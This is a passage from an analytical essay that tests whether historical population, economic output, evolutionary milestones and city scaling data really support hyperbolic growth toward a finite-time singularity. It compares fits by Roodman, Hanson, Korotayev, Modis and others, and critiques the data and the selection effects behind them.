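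Even in the period that fits the curve well, growth was less smooth than the table suggests. On the same figures, the relative growth rate rose only from 0.58% a year in the first half of the nineteenth century to 0.61% in the second, although the population grew by about a third. The rate then roughly doubled between the first half of the twentieth century and the 1950s, when vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides cut death rates in poor countries within a few years. Better technology did cause this jump, as Kremer's model requires, but its timing depended heavily on when particular medical methods spread.

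### Exponential first, hyperbolic later?

Yakovenko reaches a similar conclusion by another route, with data from Our World in Data and the World Bank. From 10,000 to 3000 BC he finds roughly exponential growth, with the population multiplying by 2.7 every 2,800 years. (The abstract prints 2,080 years, apparently by mistake.) From then until about 1700, the data follow what earlier sections called a pseudo-hyperbolic curve:

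N'/N = a + bN

Here a is 1/2,800 per year, and the second term exceeds the first once the population passes 390 million. If this growth had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today and the singular date would be 3130. Around 1693 a second curve of the same form takes over, with b about four times as large and a singular date of 2030. Only this later curve soon becomes a plain hyperbola, so Yakovenko thinks the law proposed by von Foerster and colleagues holds for the last three centuries but should not have been extended to all of history.

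He attributes the switch to fossil fuels. Between 1700 and 2000, the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide was proportional to the rise in population. In his model, more people extract more fuel, and more fuel supports more people. The correlation is real, but half of the rise in carbon dioxide since 1700 occurred after 1987, so it is weak evidence about the start of the period. In the eighteenth century coal was mainly a British fuel, while much of the world's population growth took place in China, which burned little of it. New crops from the Americas, such as maize and sweet potatoes, are a more likely cause of the growth there.

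There is also some reason to doubt that the switch happened at a sharp date. Yakovenko needs three parameters for each curve, and he placed the change where the data seemed to bend. In the McEvedy and Jones figures, k rises gradually from AD 1 to 1900, with no fourfold jump around 1700. No single hyperbola fits either data set over the whole period.

### What the ancient figures rest on

Nobody counted the world's population before modern times. The Roman and Chinese empires took censuses, but for most other places historians multiply a guess at the density by the inhabited area, or work backwards from later counts.

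The results can differ greatly. For 5000 BC, McEvedy and Jones estimate 5 million people, while the curve that Yakovenko fitted to his data gives about 23 million. His finding of early exponential growth depends on which estimates are used. In McEvedy and Jones's figures, population barely grew between 10,000 and 5000 BC and then multiplied tenfold in the next four thousand years, which is far from exponential growth.

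The 24 estimates of 1960 were not independent measurements either. The points in the article's graph come from nine works, including two editions of the *World Almanac*, two encyclopaedias and a 1906 book of facts. Von Foerster and colleagues removed estimates that looked like cross-references, but almanacs and encyclopaedias usually take their historical figures from a few specialists, whether or not they cite them. One specialist's error can therefore affect several apparently separate estimates. The quoted uncertainty of 5.5 years would be realistic only if the errors were independent.

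The fit also depended on which estimates of ancient population were in use in 1960. The formula gives 95 million people for the year 1, whereas McEvedy and Jones estimate 170 million. One point that far from the curve would have raised the typical deviation of all 24 points to at least 9%, even if the others had fitted perfectly.

Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the singular date to within 300 years from the evidence of his own time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. With McEvedy and Jones's population figures, these forecasts are much worse, and all of them are far too late. A straight line through the reciprocals of the populations in years 1 and 800 reaches zero around 3500. Lines from year 1 to 1600 and to 1800 reach it around 2325 and 2220. The predicted date gets earlier because k was rising.

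Estimates for the deep past also carry a risk of circular reasoning. Kremer took his figures for the time before 10,000 BC from the ecologist Edward Deevey, who assigned a typical density to each stage of culture and multiplied it by the area people then occupied. This method assumes that technology determines how many people the land supports. That is one of the two assumptions of Kremer's model, so the figures can't be used as evidence for it.

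### Regions cut off after the Ice Age

Kremer's other test avoids some of these problems because it compares places instead of periods. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges. This separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. These regions had almost no contact until about 1500. If more people have more ideas, the largest region should have developed the best technology and therefore the densest population.

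The ranking largely matches the prediction. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmanians had fewer kinds of tools than mainland Australians, and the people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Population density follows the same order, except that Tasmania's could have been higher than the mainland's, since estimates for the island vary fourfold.

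One can use the same figures to test the squared term in y' = ky². The test assumes that 4 million people were spread evenly over the land in 10,000 BC, and that each region then grew hyperbolically, with a per-capita growth rate proportional to its own population. Choosing k to match the Old World in 1500 then determines the predicted density in every other region.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² under y' = ky² |
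|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.9 | 4.9 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The equation is about right for Australia and Tasmania, but the Americas had six times as many people as it predicts. Kremer's figure for the Americas, 14 million, is also low. Many historians now estimate 50 million or more, which would be over twenty times the prediction. The comparison therefore supports the idea that larger populations advance faster, but not that their growth rate is strictly proportional to their size.

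The comparison of regions also can't show that the number of inventors was responsible. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals that people can domesticate, and the Old World had wheat, rice, cattle and horses. Five regions, one of which had no people left, are too few to separate the two explanations.

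## Does the history of economic output follow the curve?

Gross world product is the value of everything the world produces in a year, corrected for inflation. Its growth rate has risen enormously over the past ten thousand years, and researchers have fitted hyperbolas to gross world product that become infinite at dates ranging from 1979 to 2073. Much of this evidence repeats the population evidence, because the output figures for ancient times are mostly population multiplied by an assumed income per person.

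### Estimating output before there were statistics

Most of the historical figures come from the economist Angus Maddison, who estimated world output for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, and for many later dates. In 1998 the economic historian Brad De Long extended the series back to one million BC. He noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He used this relation to estimate ancient incomes from Kremer's ancient population growth rates.

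Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, doubts that De Long's relation holds for the millennia when most people lived close to subsistence, because it comes from a period when incomes were rising above that level. Between the years 1 and 1000, income per person rises from $404 to $494 in De Long's series but falls from $467 to $453 in Maddison's. De Long also added a fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000, because ordinary statistics don't capture much of the improvement in goods. Roodman leaves this out, since goods improved before 1800 too and he can't say by how much.

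Roodman's series uses Maddison's incomes where they exist and assumes $400 a year per person, in 1990 prices, for 10,000 BC and earlier. World output in 10,000 BC is therefore 4 million people times $400, or $1.6 billion. He fills the gaps before 1500 by letting income rise and fall with population. He points out that this gets the Black Death wrong. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the plague, but world income per person in the series falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400.

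From 10,000 BC to 1820, output in Roodman's series doubles nearly nine times. Population accounts for eight of those doublings and income per person for less than one. Between 1820 and 2019, output doubles another 6.6 times, and more than half of those doublings come from income per person. So only the last two centuries of the output series add much information to the population figures.

### One date for population and the stock market

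Johansen and Sornette reported that population and economic data both pointed to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. The ten-year window comes from the population data alone, so it does not show that two separate estimates agreed. They fitted a hyperbola with waves in it, each lasting about a third as long as the one before, to eight versions of the UN's population figures. Most versions left out a few of the first or last points, and seven of the eight gave compatible dates. The window therefore measures how far the date moves when a few points change. The full data also allowed a second solution, with a singularity in 2079.

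For world output, they tried only 2040, 2050 and 2060 as the singular date, and the curve described the data quite well with each. They also fitted the logarithm of output rather than output itself. If the logarithm grows hyperbolically, output grows as the exponential of a hyperbola, which is far faster than growth under y' = ky². Population and output would then follow different laws, even if they shared a singular date.

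Of the economic series, only American share prices produced singularity dates of their own. A simple curve with the date left free gave 2068 for the Dow Jones index and 2067 for the S&P. A more elaborate formula with oscillations gave 2053 for the Dow, but only after Johansen and Sornette discarded most of the fits because some of the other parameters looked implausible. The curve they chose had the Dow reaching 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. The index passed 36,000 in late 2021 and 40,000 in 2024, and ended 2025 below 50,000.

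### Roodman's random shocks

A plague has lasting effects on output because it shrinks the economy, and under the hyperbolic equation a smaller economy grows more slowly. Fitting a smooth curve to history misses this, because it treats each deviation as an error that doesn't affect later output. Roodman added random shocks to the equation to capture such effects, as he explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his account for general readers. The shocks also let him handle unevenly spaced data, since his first two observations are 5,000 years apart and his last two are only nine years apart. He also hoped they would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable.

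Informally, his equation for output Y is

Y'/Y = sY^B + δ + a random shock.

The constant s sets the speed of growth, and δ is a small, steady loss, such as tools wearing out or people forgetting skills. B equals the exponent p minus 1. After each shock, growth continues from the new level.

Roodman fitted the model to 35 observations between 10,000 BC and 2019. He left out earlier dates because people may not have had language for much of that time, and without it ideas would have spread differently. After 1950 he used one observation per decade, since yearly figures contain short booms and recessions that could hide the long-run trend. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so p is about 1.55. At that value, an economy twice as large grows about 46% faster, compared with 100% faster under y' = ky².

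Starting from output in 2019, half of the simulated paths become infinite by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. The shocks didn't soften the result, although Roodman had hoped they would. At its current size, output grows so strongly in the model that the probability of it never becoming infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of histories simulated from 10,000 BC. This is a fairly weak test because the simulated histories differ so much. Of twenty that Roodman plotted, one explodes by 3000 BC and others still have not exploded by AD 5000. Comparing growth rates, as the table does, is a more demanding test. The last column gives the growth rate that Roodman's fitted constants imply at the logarithmic midpoint of each period's output range.

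| Period | World output, billions of 1990 dollars | Actual growth, % a year | Growth under the fitted equation, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 1.6 to 2.0 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 5000–1000 BC | 2.0 to 22 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 22 to 78 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 1–1000 | 78 to 120 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 1000–1500 | 120 to 274 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 1500–1820 | 274 to 741 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 1820–1870 | 741 to 1,128 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
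| 1870–1913 | 1,128 to 2,767 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 1913–1950 | 2,767 to 5,318 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1950–1973 | 5,318 to 16,009 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| 1973–2000 | 16,009 to 36,806 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 2000–2019 | 36,806 to 73,640 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

The equation fits the broad pattern, since the growth rate of output rises several hundredfold and the fitted rate rises with it. But growth was only a quarter of the fitted rate in the first millennium AD and more than twice the fitted rate between 1870 and 1913. Growth has been slower than the fitted rate since 1973, and in 2019 output grew by 2.9%, compared with about 7% from the equation.

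Roodman measured these surprises by fitting the model only to the data before each date and then simulating forwards. Output in 1820 was larger than in about 95% of the simulations, and 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. Output in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 was low compared with the simulations. If the model were correct, the surprises would be independent of each other. A statistical test on the full fit rejects this, since so strong a pattern would arise by chance only 0.7% of the time. Roodman concludes that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

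The same method gives very different results for population and income per person, the two parts of output. World population has almost the same exponent, 1.56, but its median singular date is 2175, so the method doesn't reproduce Johansen and Sornette's common date. The model fits income per person poorly. Half of the simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC reach infinite income by about 6800 BC, because the model can't reproduce thousands of years of near-constant income followed by a sudden rise.

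### Hanson's eras

The economist Robin Hanson explains the acceleration as a series of exponentials rather than a hyperbola. In his account, the economy grows at a constant rate for a long time, until a new way of producing things takes over and growth settles at a much higher constant rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted this model to De Long's series, after replacing the oldest population figures and extending them to two million BC.

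| Era | Doubling time | Date from which it dominates output |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

An extra parameter for each transition determines how abruptly each era replaces the last. The fitted change to farming is sharp, which Hanson finds plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. The change to industry is very gradual, since industrial technology also improved farming. The world economy was still midway through this transition when he wrote, so output was doubling about every 15 years instead of every 6.3.

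Hanson's curve misses the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for his best hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004. This comparison somewhat favors his model of separate eras, which has eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola has at most three. The extra parameters help a lot with 54 data points that bunch together in recent centuries. A simpler version that sums four exponentials fits almost as well, but it needs an extra era between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, for which Hanson found no natural interpretation.

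The two accounts predict different futures. On a hyperbola with p = 1.55 and a singularity in 2047, growth reaches 10% a year around 2029 and 30% around 2041. Under Hanson's model, growth settles at the industrial rate until another era begins. Each era so far has grown about 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before, if the growth of animal brains counts as an era before hunting. If the next era outpaced industry by the same factors, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At one doubling every two weeks, output would grow about 67-million-fold in a year, but the growth rate would stay constant and there would be no singularity.

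Steady growth over several decades fits Hanson's model more easily than Roodman's. But the preferred version of Hanson's model predicted that growth would speed up towards 11% a year, at which output doubles every 6.3 years. In Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double to its 2019 level.

The date of the next era is even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting did, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996. The four-exponential version gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. Hanson expected the next transition within a century or so, but two or three past transitions are too few to estimate its timing or size.

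A sequence of eras can also end in a singularity. If the economy doubled the same number of times in every era but grew 150 times as fast in each era as in the one before, each era would last 1/150 as long as the last, and infinitely many eras would fit into a finite time. Roodman points this out, but Hanson considers an infinite series of eras unreasonable.

### How much depends on the Industrial Revolution

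Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) questions whether the data support a hyperbola. He argues that the early figures are too unreliable to establish a law of growth, and that the reliable ones mainly record a single event, the industrial transition. One large jump in growth would make growth look correlated with size even if size had no effect on growth.

Roodman's figures support much of this. Growth was a little faster between 5000 and 1000 BC than in the first millennium AD, although output was on average about 14 times as large in the later period. Much of the acceleration before 1500 depends on the near-zero growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC, the period with the least certain figures. Growth in the table stays at or below about 0.3% before 1820 and at or above 1.8% after 1870. Roodman's tests firmly reject constant exponential growth, but they would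 also reject it if growth had simply jumped once from slow to fast.

Roodman replied in a comment on the essay that Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim. Garfinkel's hyperbolic hypothesis makes the growth rate proportional to size, which means B = 1. Any B above zero leads to a singularity if the curve continues, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. His mathematics is correct, and rejecting B = 1 does not rule out his model. But the reply does not show whether growth rose smoothly with size or in one or two jumps. On that question, Roodman argues from simplicity in his paper, warning against assuming a complete break in history when one equation might describe the periods before and after it.

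Tom Davidson relies less on the ancient data. In his report for Open Philanthropy, where Roodman also worked, he notes that growth accelerated even within the past 300 years, both in total output and in income per person in the leading economies. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Davidson thinks that even people who distrust all the detailed models should not rule out another increase. This evidence is a reasonable answer to the claim that growth can't change, but it is equally compatible with Hanson's eras. Their colleague Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth.

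Ron Nielsen takes the opposite position to Garfinkel. In *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, he fits a hyperbola with p = 2 to Maddison's figures and concludes that there was no industrial take-off, because the reciprocal of output falls in a straight line through the whole period. He says that the economy left the curve in about 1950 but has stayed close to it since.

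With Nielsen's own constants, the hyperbola becomes infinite around 1979, so output can't have stayed close to it. The curve also fits the industrial period badly. It gives world output of about $1.75 trillion in 1913, compared with $2.77 trillion in Roodman's series, and growth of 1.2% a year between 1870 and 1913 instead of 2.1%. The gap in 1913 is hard to see on Nielsen's plot of reciprocals, where it is only about 1% of the height at which the line starts.

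### Why income per person stopped accelerating

Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years, which is the hardest fact for any hyperbolic theory to explain. World output rose about 65-fold between 1870 and 2019, so with p = 1.55 its growth rate should have risen tenfold. Some of the rise in world growth after 1870 came from faster population growth, and later also from poorer countries copying technology that the leaders already had. Growth did not speed up in the leading economies, which have to find new ideas for themselves.

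Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019) and Davidson's report both explain that the feedback loop in Kremer's model broke when parents in richer countries began to have fewer children, so greater wealth no longer led to more people. Davidson dates the break to about 1880, when this change was under way in the leading countries, while Alexander puts it around 1960, when world population growth was near its peak.

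Output has increasing returns when labour, capital and technology all grow. If the population stops growing in response to output, capital and technology have to sustain the acceleration alone, and Davidson argues that their returns have not been high enough. He thinks there is about a 75% chance that models like Jones's correctly explain the recent steady growth. In these models, a growing number of researchers offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

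American history is a partial test of the idea that population drives growth. Roodman notes that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same rate. If only the number of people mattered, income growth should have slowed. Davidson answers that the number of researchers kept growing exponentially. The share of people who do research can rise for a long time but not forever, so his explanation predicts slower growth per person as population levels off. It also predicts that growth would accelerate again if something else, such as AI systems, did the research that additional people would have done.

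Roodman accepts that steady growth is real but thinks it needs more explaining than acceleration does. Models where all inputs respond to output produce steady growth only if their parameters take exact values. In 2020, the economist Pietro Peretto proposed a model that avoids this problem. In it, faster innovation attracts new firms, which spread research spending more thinly and hold growth steady. Davidson finds it hard to accept the model's implications that the number of firms must grow faster than the population and that banning new firms would send output to infinity.

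Economists who make long-run forecasts mostly expect the steady trend to continue. In the survey that Davidson considers the most comprehensive, the average forecast was that income per person would grow 2.1% a year up to 2100, and every expert was at least 90% sure growth would average less than 5%. However, the survey gave them growth rates only for the twentieth century and had no question specifically about a large acceleration.

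### Why the fitted date is usually a few decades away

Several of the singular dates fitted to world output have already passed.

| Fit | Data | Exponent p | Singular date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen | AD 1 to about 1950 | 2 | 1979 |
| Hanson's hyperbola | 2 million BC–2000 | not stated | 2004 |
| Roodman, with De Long's figures | 10,000 BC–2000 | 1.52 | 2022 |
| Roodman | 10,000 BC–2000 | 1.60 | 2031 |
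| Roodman | 1 million BC–2019, by decade after 1950 | 1.63 | 2041 |
| Roodman, preferred | 10,000 BC–2019, by decade after 1950 | 1.55 | 2047 |
| Roodman | 1 million BC–2019, yearly after 1950 | 1.52 | 2060 |
| Roodman | 10,000 BC–2019, yearly after 1950 | 1.43 | 2073 |

Roodman's fitted curve reaches its singularity in 2047 if the data run through 2019, and in 2031 if they end in 2000. The predicted singularity was therefore 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. The date will move later again whenever output grows more slowly than the curve requires and someone refits the curve.

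When the singular date is estimated from the data, it must fall after the last observation, because every measured output is finite. How far ahead it falls depends largely on current growth. For y' = ky^p with p > 1, the time left before the singularity is 1/((p − 1)g), where g is the present growth rate. With growth of 3% to 4% and p between 1.5 and 2, this gives 25 to 67 years. A hyperbola fitted to an economy growing at these rates is therefore likely to have a singularity within a lifetime, whether or not the economy is heading for one.

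The singularity date implied by Roodman's series varies widely with the period used. With p at 1.55, average growth in the first millennium BC puts the singularity around AD 940, growth in the first millennium AD puts it around 4800, and growth between 1000 and 1500 puts it around 2350. Alexander writes that economic progress followed a "near-perfect straight line" towards the early twenty-first century for all of human history. But his graph shows time as years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which fixes the end point in advance and compresses ancient history so much that an error of several centuries is hard to see.

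Roodman checked whether errors in the ancient figures could explain his result. In one test he multiplied the figures by a factor that is largest for the oldest dates, about 2.7 in 10,000 BC, and in another he divided them by the same factor. The median date moved only to 2043 and 2050. This is reassuring if historians have consistently guessed too low or too high. The tests don't cover errors that change the shape of the curve, for example if output was much larger than estimated in 5000 BC but not in AD 1. Such errors are possible because the output figures depend on population estimates that share sources.

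The series also contains less information than its number of observations suggests. Roodman's series has 21 dates before 1500. Maddison estimated income for two of them, and Roodman assumed it for 10,000 BC. Income for the other 18 is interpolated to follow population, so those points aren't independent evidence of how income behaved. If the real events were the transitions to farming and to industry, even perfect figures for every year would contain only two examples of the kind of change the curve is supposed to predict.

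## Do evolution, technology and cities show the same curve?

Some supporters of the hyperbola look beyond population and output estimates to turning points in the history of life and technology, which they argue follow one another ever more quickly. The best-known example is the "Canonical Milestones" chart in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which shows 27 events, from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet, with gaps that shrink from billions of years to decades.

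Kurzweil took the events from *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002), which combined thirteen sets of milestones from different scientific sources. The list, which counts back from 2000, includes the origin of life 4 billion years ago, the first mammals 210 million years ago, stone tools 2.2 million years ago, agriculture 11,000 years ago and the Industrial Revolution 225 years ago.

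### Why shrinking gaps give a straight line

Kurzweil's chart plots the time from each event to the next against the time before the present, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points lie close to a straight line. This happens whenever each gap is a fixed share of the time left before some date t*. If x years are left and the share is one half, the gap is x/2, and

log(gap) = log(x) − log(2).

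On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with a slope of 1. Changing the share moves the line up or down but leaves the slope unchanged. The gaps add up to a finite time, as the doubling times of hyperbolic growth do, so infinitely many events fit in before t*.

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who compiled a list of his own, plotted one divided by the gap, which gives the rate of milestones per year. If each gap is the time left divided by a constant C, the rate is

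y = C/(t* − t),

which solves y' = y²/C. This is y' = ky² with k = 1/C. The hyperbola therefore describes the rate at which milestones occur. Their number grows with the logarithm of 1/(t* − t), which also becomes infinite at t*, but far more slowly.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted this curve to both lists. For Modis's events, the rate is 2.054/(2029 − t) milestones per year, or about one per century around 1829 and one per thousand years around AD 29. For Panov's, it is close to 1.9/(2027 − t). Kurzweil called the acceleration exponential, and according to Sandberg he concluded that the rate doubles every decade. That can only be true for a short time, because a rate that had always doubled every decade would have been about 10³⁰ times lower a thousand years ago.

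Other fits give quite different dates. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto refitted both lists by another method in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2025). The table also includes Sergey Grinchenko's list and Gerald Hawkins's equation, which is based on five changes in human thinking that he called "mindsteps".

| List | Who fitted it | Singular date |
|---|---|---|
| Modis | Korotayev | 2029 |
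| Modis | Bellina and colleagues | 2058 |
| Panov | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 |
| Panov | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Grinchenko | Grinchenko | 1981 |
| Hawkins | Hawkins | 2053 |

Part of the disagreement over the singularity date implied by Modis's list comes from a mistake. Bellina and colleagues counted his dates back from 2020 instead of 2000, and correcting this moves the singularity from 2058 to about 2038. The date would be uncertain even without the mistake, because only the last few events determine it. Moving t* by a thousand years makes no visible difference to a gap of 100 million years. With Korotayev's constant of 2.054, the gap between Modis's milestones of 1900 and 1950 implies a singularity in 2003, while the gap from 1950 to 1995 implies 2042.

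### The same line without any acceleration

People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber (2006) asked whether the apparent convergence he had observed might simply be a by-product of how humans allocate memory to the past. Schmidhuber (2012) describes this convergence as a speeding-up of notable events over 40,000 years of human history. Sandberg adds that more records survive from recent times, that events close to us may seem more dramatic, and that people who expect a singularity are more likely to fit a curve that has one.

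An invented history shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose equally important events have happened once every 10 years for the past 10,240 years, with no acceleration. A historian can't list all 1,024 events, so she picks the ones from 10, 20 and 40 years ago and so on, doubling the distance each time.

| Listed event, years ago | Years to the next listed event | Events left out in between |
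|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 5,120 | 511 |
| 5,120 | 2,560 | 255 |
| 2,560 | 1,280 | 127 |
| 1,280 | 640 | 63 |
| 640 | 320 | 31 |
| 320 | 160 | 15 |
| 160 | 80 | 7 |
| 80 | 40 | 3 |
| 40 | 20 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | | |

Each gap is half the time before the present, so the historian's rate of milestones is 2 divided by that time. This is almost exactly Korotayev's formula with the present as the singular date, but the acceleration comes entirely from the events she left out.

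Modis's real list has a similar spacing. The gap between one event and the next is 34% to 75% of the time from the earlier event to 2000, except for the last gap, which is 90%. On average, each event is 2.3 times closer to 2000 than the one before.

Such a list will fit the curve well almost regardless of which events are on it. Korotayev reports that the curve explains 99.9% of the variation in the rates, but the gaps range from 45 years to 6 billion years, a factor of more than 100 million. On a logarithmic scale covering eight powers of ten, a gap twice as long as the curve predicts misses the line by only 0.3 of a power of ten. The gaps also can't be far too long, because the next event has to happen before the list ends.

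### Whether independent lists help

Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts about the milestones, including their selection and dates, until he compared Modis's list with Panov's. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, and neither knew of the other's work. Modis used Western sources, among them *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a private communication from a Nobel laureate in biochemistry. Panov used thirty sources, eighteen of them Russian, and none of which Modis used. Only the origin of life has much the same name and date on both lists. Korotayev was astonished that such different lists gave nearly the same curve.

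Independent sources haven't copied each other, but they may still share a habit of selection. A second historian of the invented world might choose events from 9,000, 3,500, 2,100, 800, 500, 170, 120, 50 and 30 years ago. Her list has no date in common with the first, yet each gap is between 29% and 66% of the earlier event's age, so the gaps follow roughly the same line. The more important recent detail seems to historians in general, the more their lists will agree.

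Korotayev also notes that the singular dates nearly match the 2026 date that von Foerster and colleagues found for world population. He cites Alexey Fomin's calculation that population grew by about the same factor, roughly 2.5 to 2.8, between each of Panov's revolutions in human history and the next. The gaps between revolutions shrank by a similar factor, so the rate of revolutions was roughly proportional to population. That would fit Kremer's idea that more people produce more inventions. But on a hyperbola, population grows by a factor of 2.7 whenever the time left before the singularity shrinks by a factor of 2.7. Any list of events spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale of time left will therefore show Fomin's pattern, whether or not the events were related to population.

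Lists of milestones written centuries ago could be a better test of whether the acceleration is real or comes from selective memory. If it is real, milestones chosen by a scholar in 1500 should converge on roughly the same date as Modis's, but if it comes from selective memory, they should converge on a date soon after 1500. Cutting Modis's list off at 1500 doesn't work, because he chose even the oldest events from the viewpoint of 2000.

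The objection shows that the straight line is very weak evidence for a hyperbola. There is still good reason to think history accelerated, because world output grew far faster in the twentieth century than in the first millennium AD, and that comparison doesn't depend on a list of milestones. The starting point also matters. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) describes a decelerating pattern in the first few billion years of the universe, so the hyperbola can't be a law for all of cosmic history.

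### Modis's forecast of a slowdown

Modis never expected a singularity. He treats all milestones as equally important and defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The added complexity is then proportional to one divided by that time, which is also Panov's rate. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explains that the same data can be read as a run-up to a singularity or as the first half of a logistic curve. Modis preferred the logistic and concluded in 2002 that the rate of change had already reached its maximum.

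Twenty years later, Modis updated that forecast and reported that none of the milestones the exponential trend had predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. The hyperbola also gives too many milestones by his count. Korotayev's formula, starting from the Internet in 1995, puts the next ones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the summer of 2026. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, counts only one in that period, artificial intelligence, which he dates to 2023.

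In this latest study, Modis uses 14 milestones since the domestication of fire. He fits a bell-shaped curve, the derivative of a logistic, to the complexity that each milestone adds, and measures progress along the curve by milestone number instead of date. The curve peaks at milestone 13.7, or about now, and the next milestone should follow around 2050.

But the fit uses only the first thirteen milestones, all of which are on the rising side of the bell. The last four gaps are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the evidence for a slowdown is two or three gaps that shrank less than earlier ones. If Modis had dated AI to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the last gap would have been 17 years and the slowdown much less obvious. He has changed dates by larger proportions before. His 2002 list put the domestication of fire 325,000 years ago, after the emergence of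 *Homo sapiens*, while the new list puts it 700,000 years ago, before *Homo sapiens*.

The two readings predict different dates for the next milestone. Up to the Industrial Revolution, the gaps in the new list shrank by a factor of about 2.5 at each step. If they shrink by that factor again, the next milestone will come around 2034, sixteen years before Modis expects it. Testing these predictions would still require someone to decide what counts as a milestone.

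Korotayev also expects a slowdown. He takes the singular date as a sign of an inflection point and thinks growth began to slow a few decades before that date, as population growth did. A fitted hyperbola has no inflection point, so this conclusion comes from population and other evidence.

### Wages and patents in large cities

Researchers can count a city's wages and patents without choosing historical turning points. Luís Bettencourt, José Lobo, Dirk Helbing, Christian Kühnert and Geoffrey West compared cities in the United States, Germany and China in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (*PNAS*, 2007). *A synergetic perspective on urban scaling, urban regulatory focus and their interrelations* gives their scaling law as

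Y = Y₀·N^β,

where N is a city's population, Y is the quantity of interest and Y₀ sets its level at a given time. Housing and household electricity use rise about in proportion to population, so β is near 1. Road surface and the length of electrical cables rise more slowly, with β below 1, because people in large cities share infrastructure. Wages, patents and economic output rise faster than population, but so do crime and disease, as *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* points out. People even walk faster in larger cities.

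For wealth and innovation, β is around 1.15. *Universities Scale Like Cities* translates this into a gain of about 15% for every doubling of population, but the gain per person is 11%, because 2^0.15 is 1.11. A city of 2 million people should have 2.2 times the patents of a city of 1 million. The exponent is an average, and individual cities deviate from it. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations*, warn that ordinary per-capita figures mix up the effect of a city's size with its local character.

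Bettencourt and his co-authors then turned this comparison into an equation for growth. As Sandberg presents it, a city of size X has resources Y₀X^β. It spends R per unit of size on upkeep each year, and each additional unit of size costs E. Whatever remains after upkeep pays for expansion:

X' = (Y₀/E)·X^β − (R/E)·X.

If β is below 1, the city's size approaches a limit, as an animal's does. If β is above 1 and resources exceed upkeep, the city's relative growth rate rises with its size, which leads to a finite-time singularity.

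With β at 1.15, this feedback is much weaker than in y' = ky². Ignoring upkeep, a city that initially grows 2% a year would reach its singularity after 333 years instead of 50. Each doubling would take 90% as long as the one before.

Bettencourt and his co-authors didn't expect any city to reach the singularity. They argued that a city would run short of resources and collapse unless an innovation changed the constraints and started a new cycle of growth. The time available in each cycle is proportional to 1/X^(β−1), where X is the city's size at the start of the cycle, so larger cities need innovations more often. If a city doubles in every cycle, each cycle is about 10% shorter than the last. Infinitely many cycles would then take only about ten times as long as the first, so the innovations postpone the singularity without removing it.

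The scaling exponents come from comparing cities of different sizes, whereas the singularity and the ever-faster innovations come from an equation that describes one city as it grows. Using the exponents in that equation assumes that a small city that doubles will become like today's cities of twice its size, and that it will spend its extra income on further growth. In practice, higher wages may go into consumption, and a city often grows by attracting people from elsewhere, which can't increase the population of all cities indefinitely.

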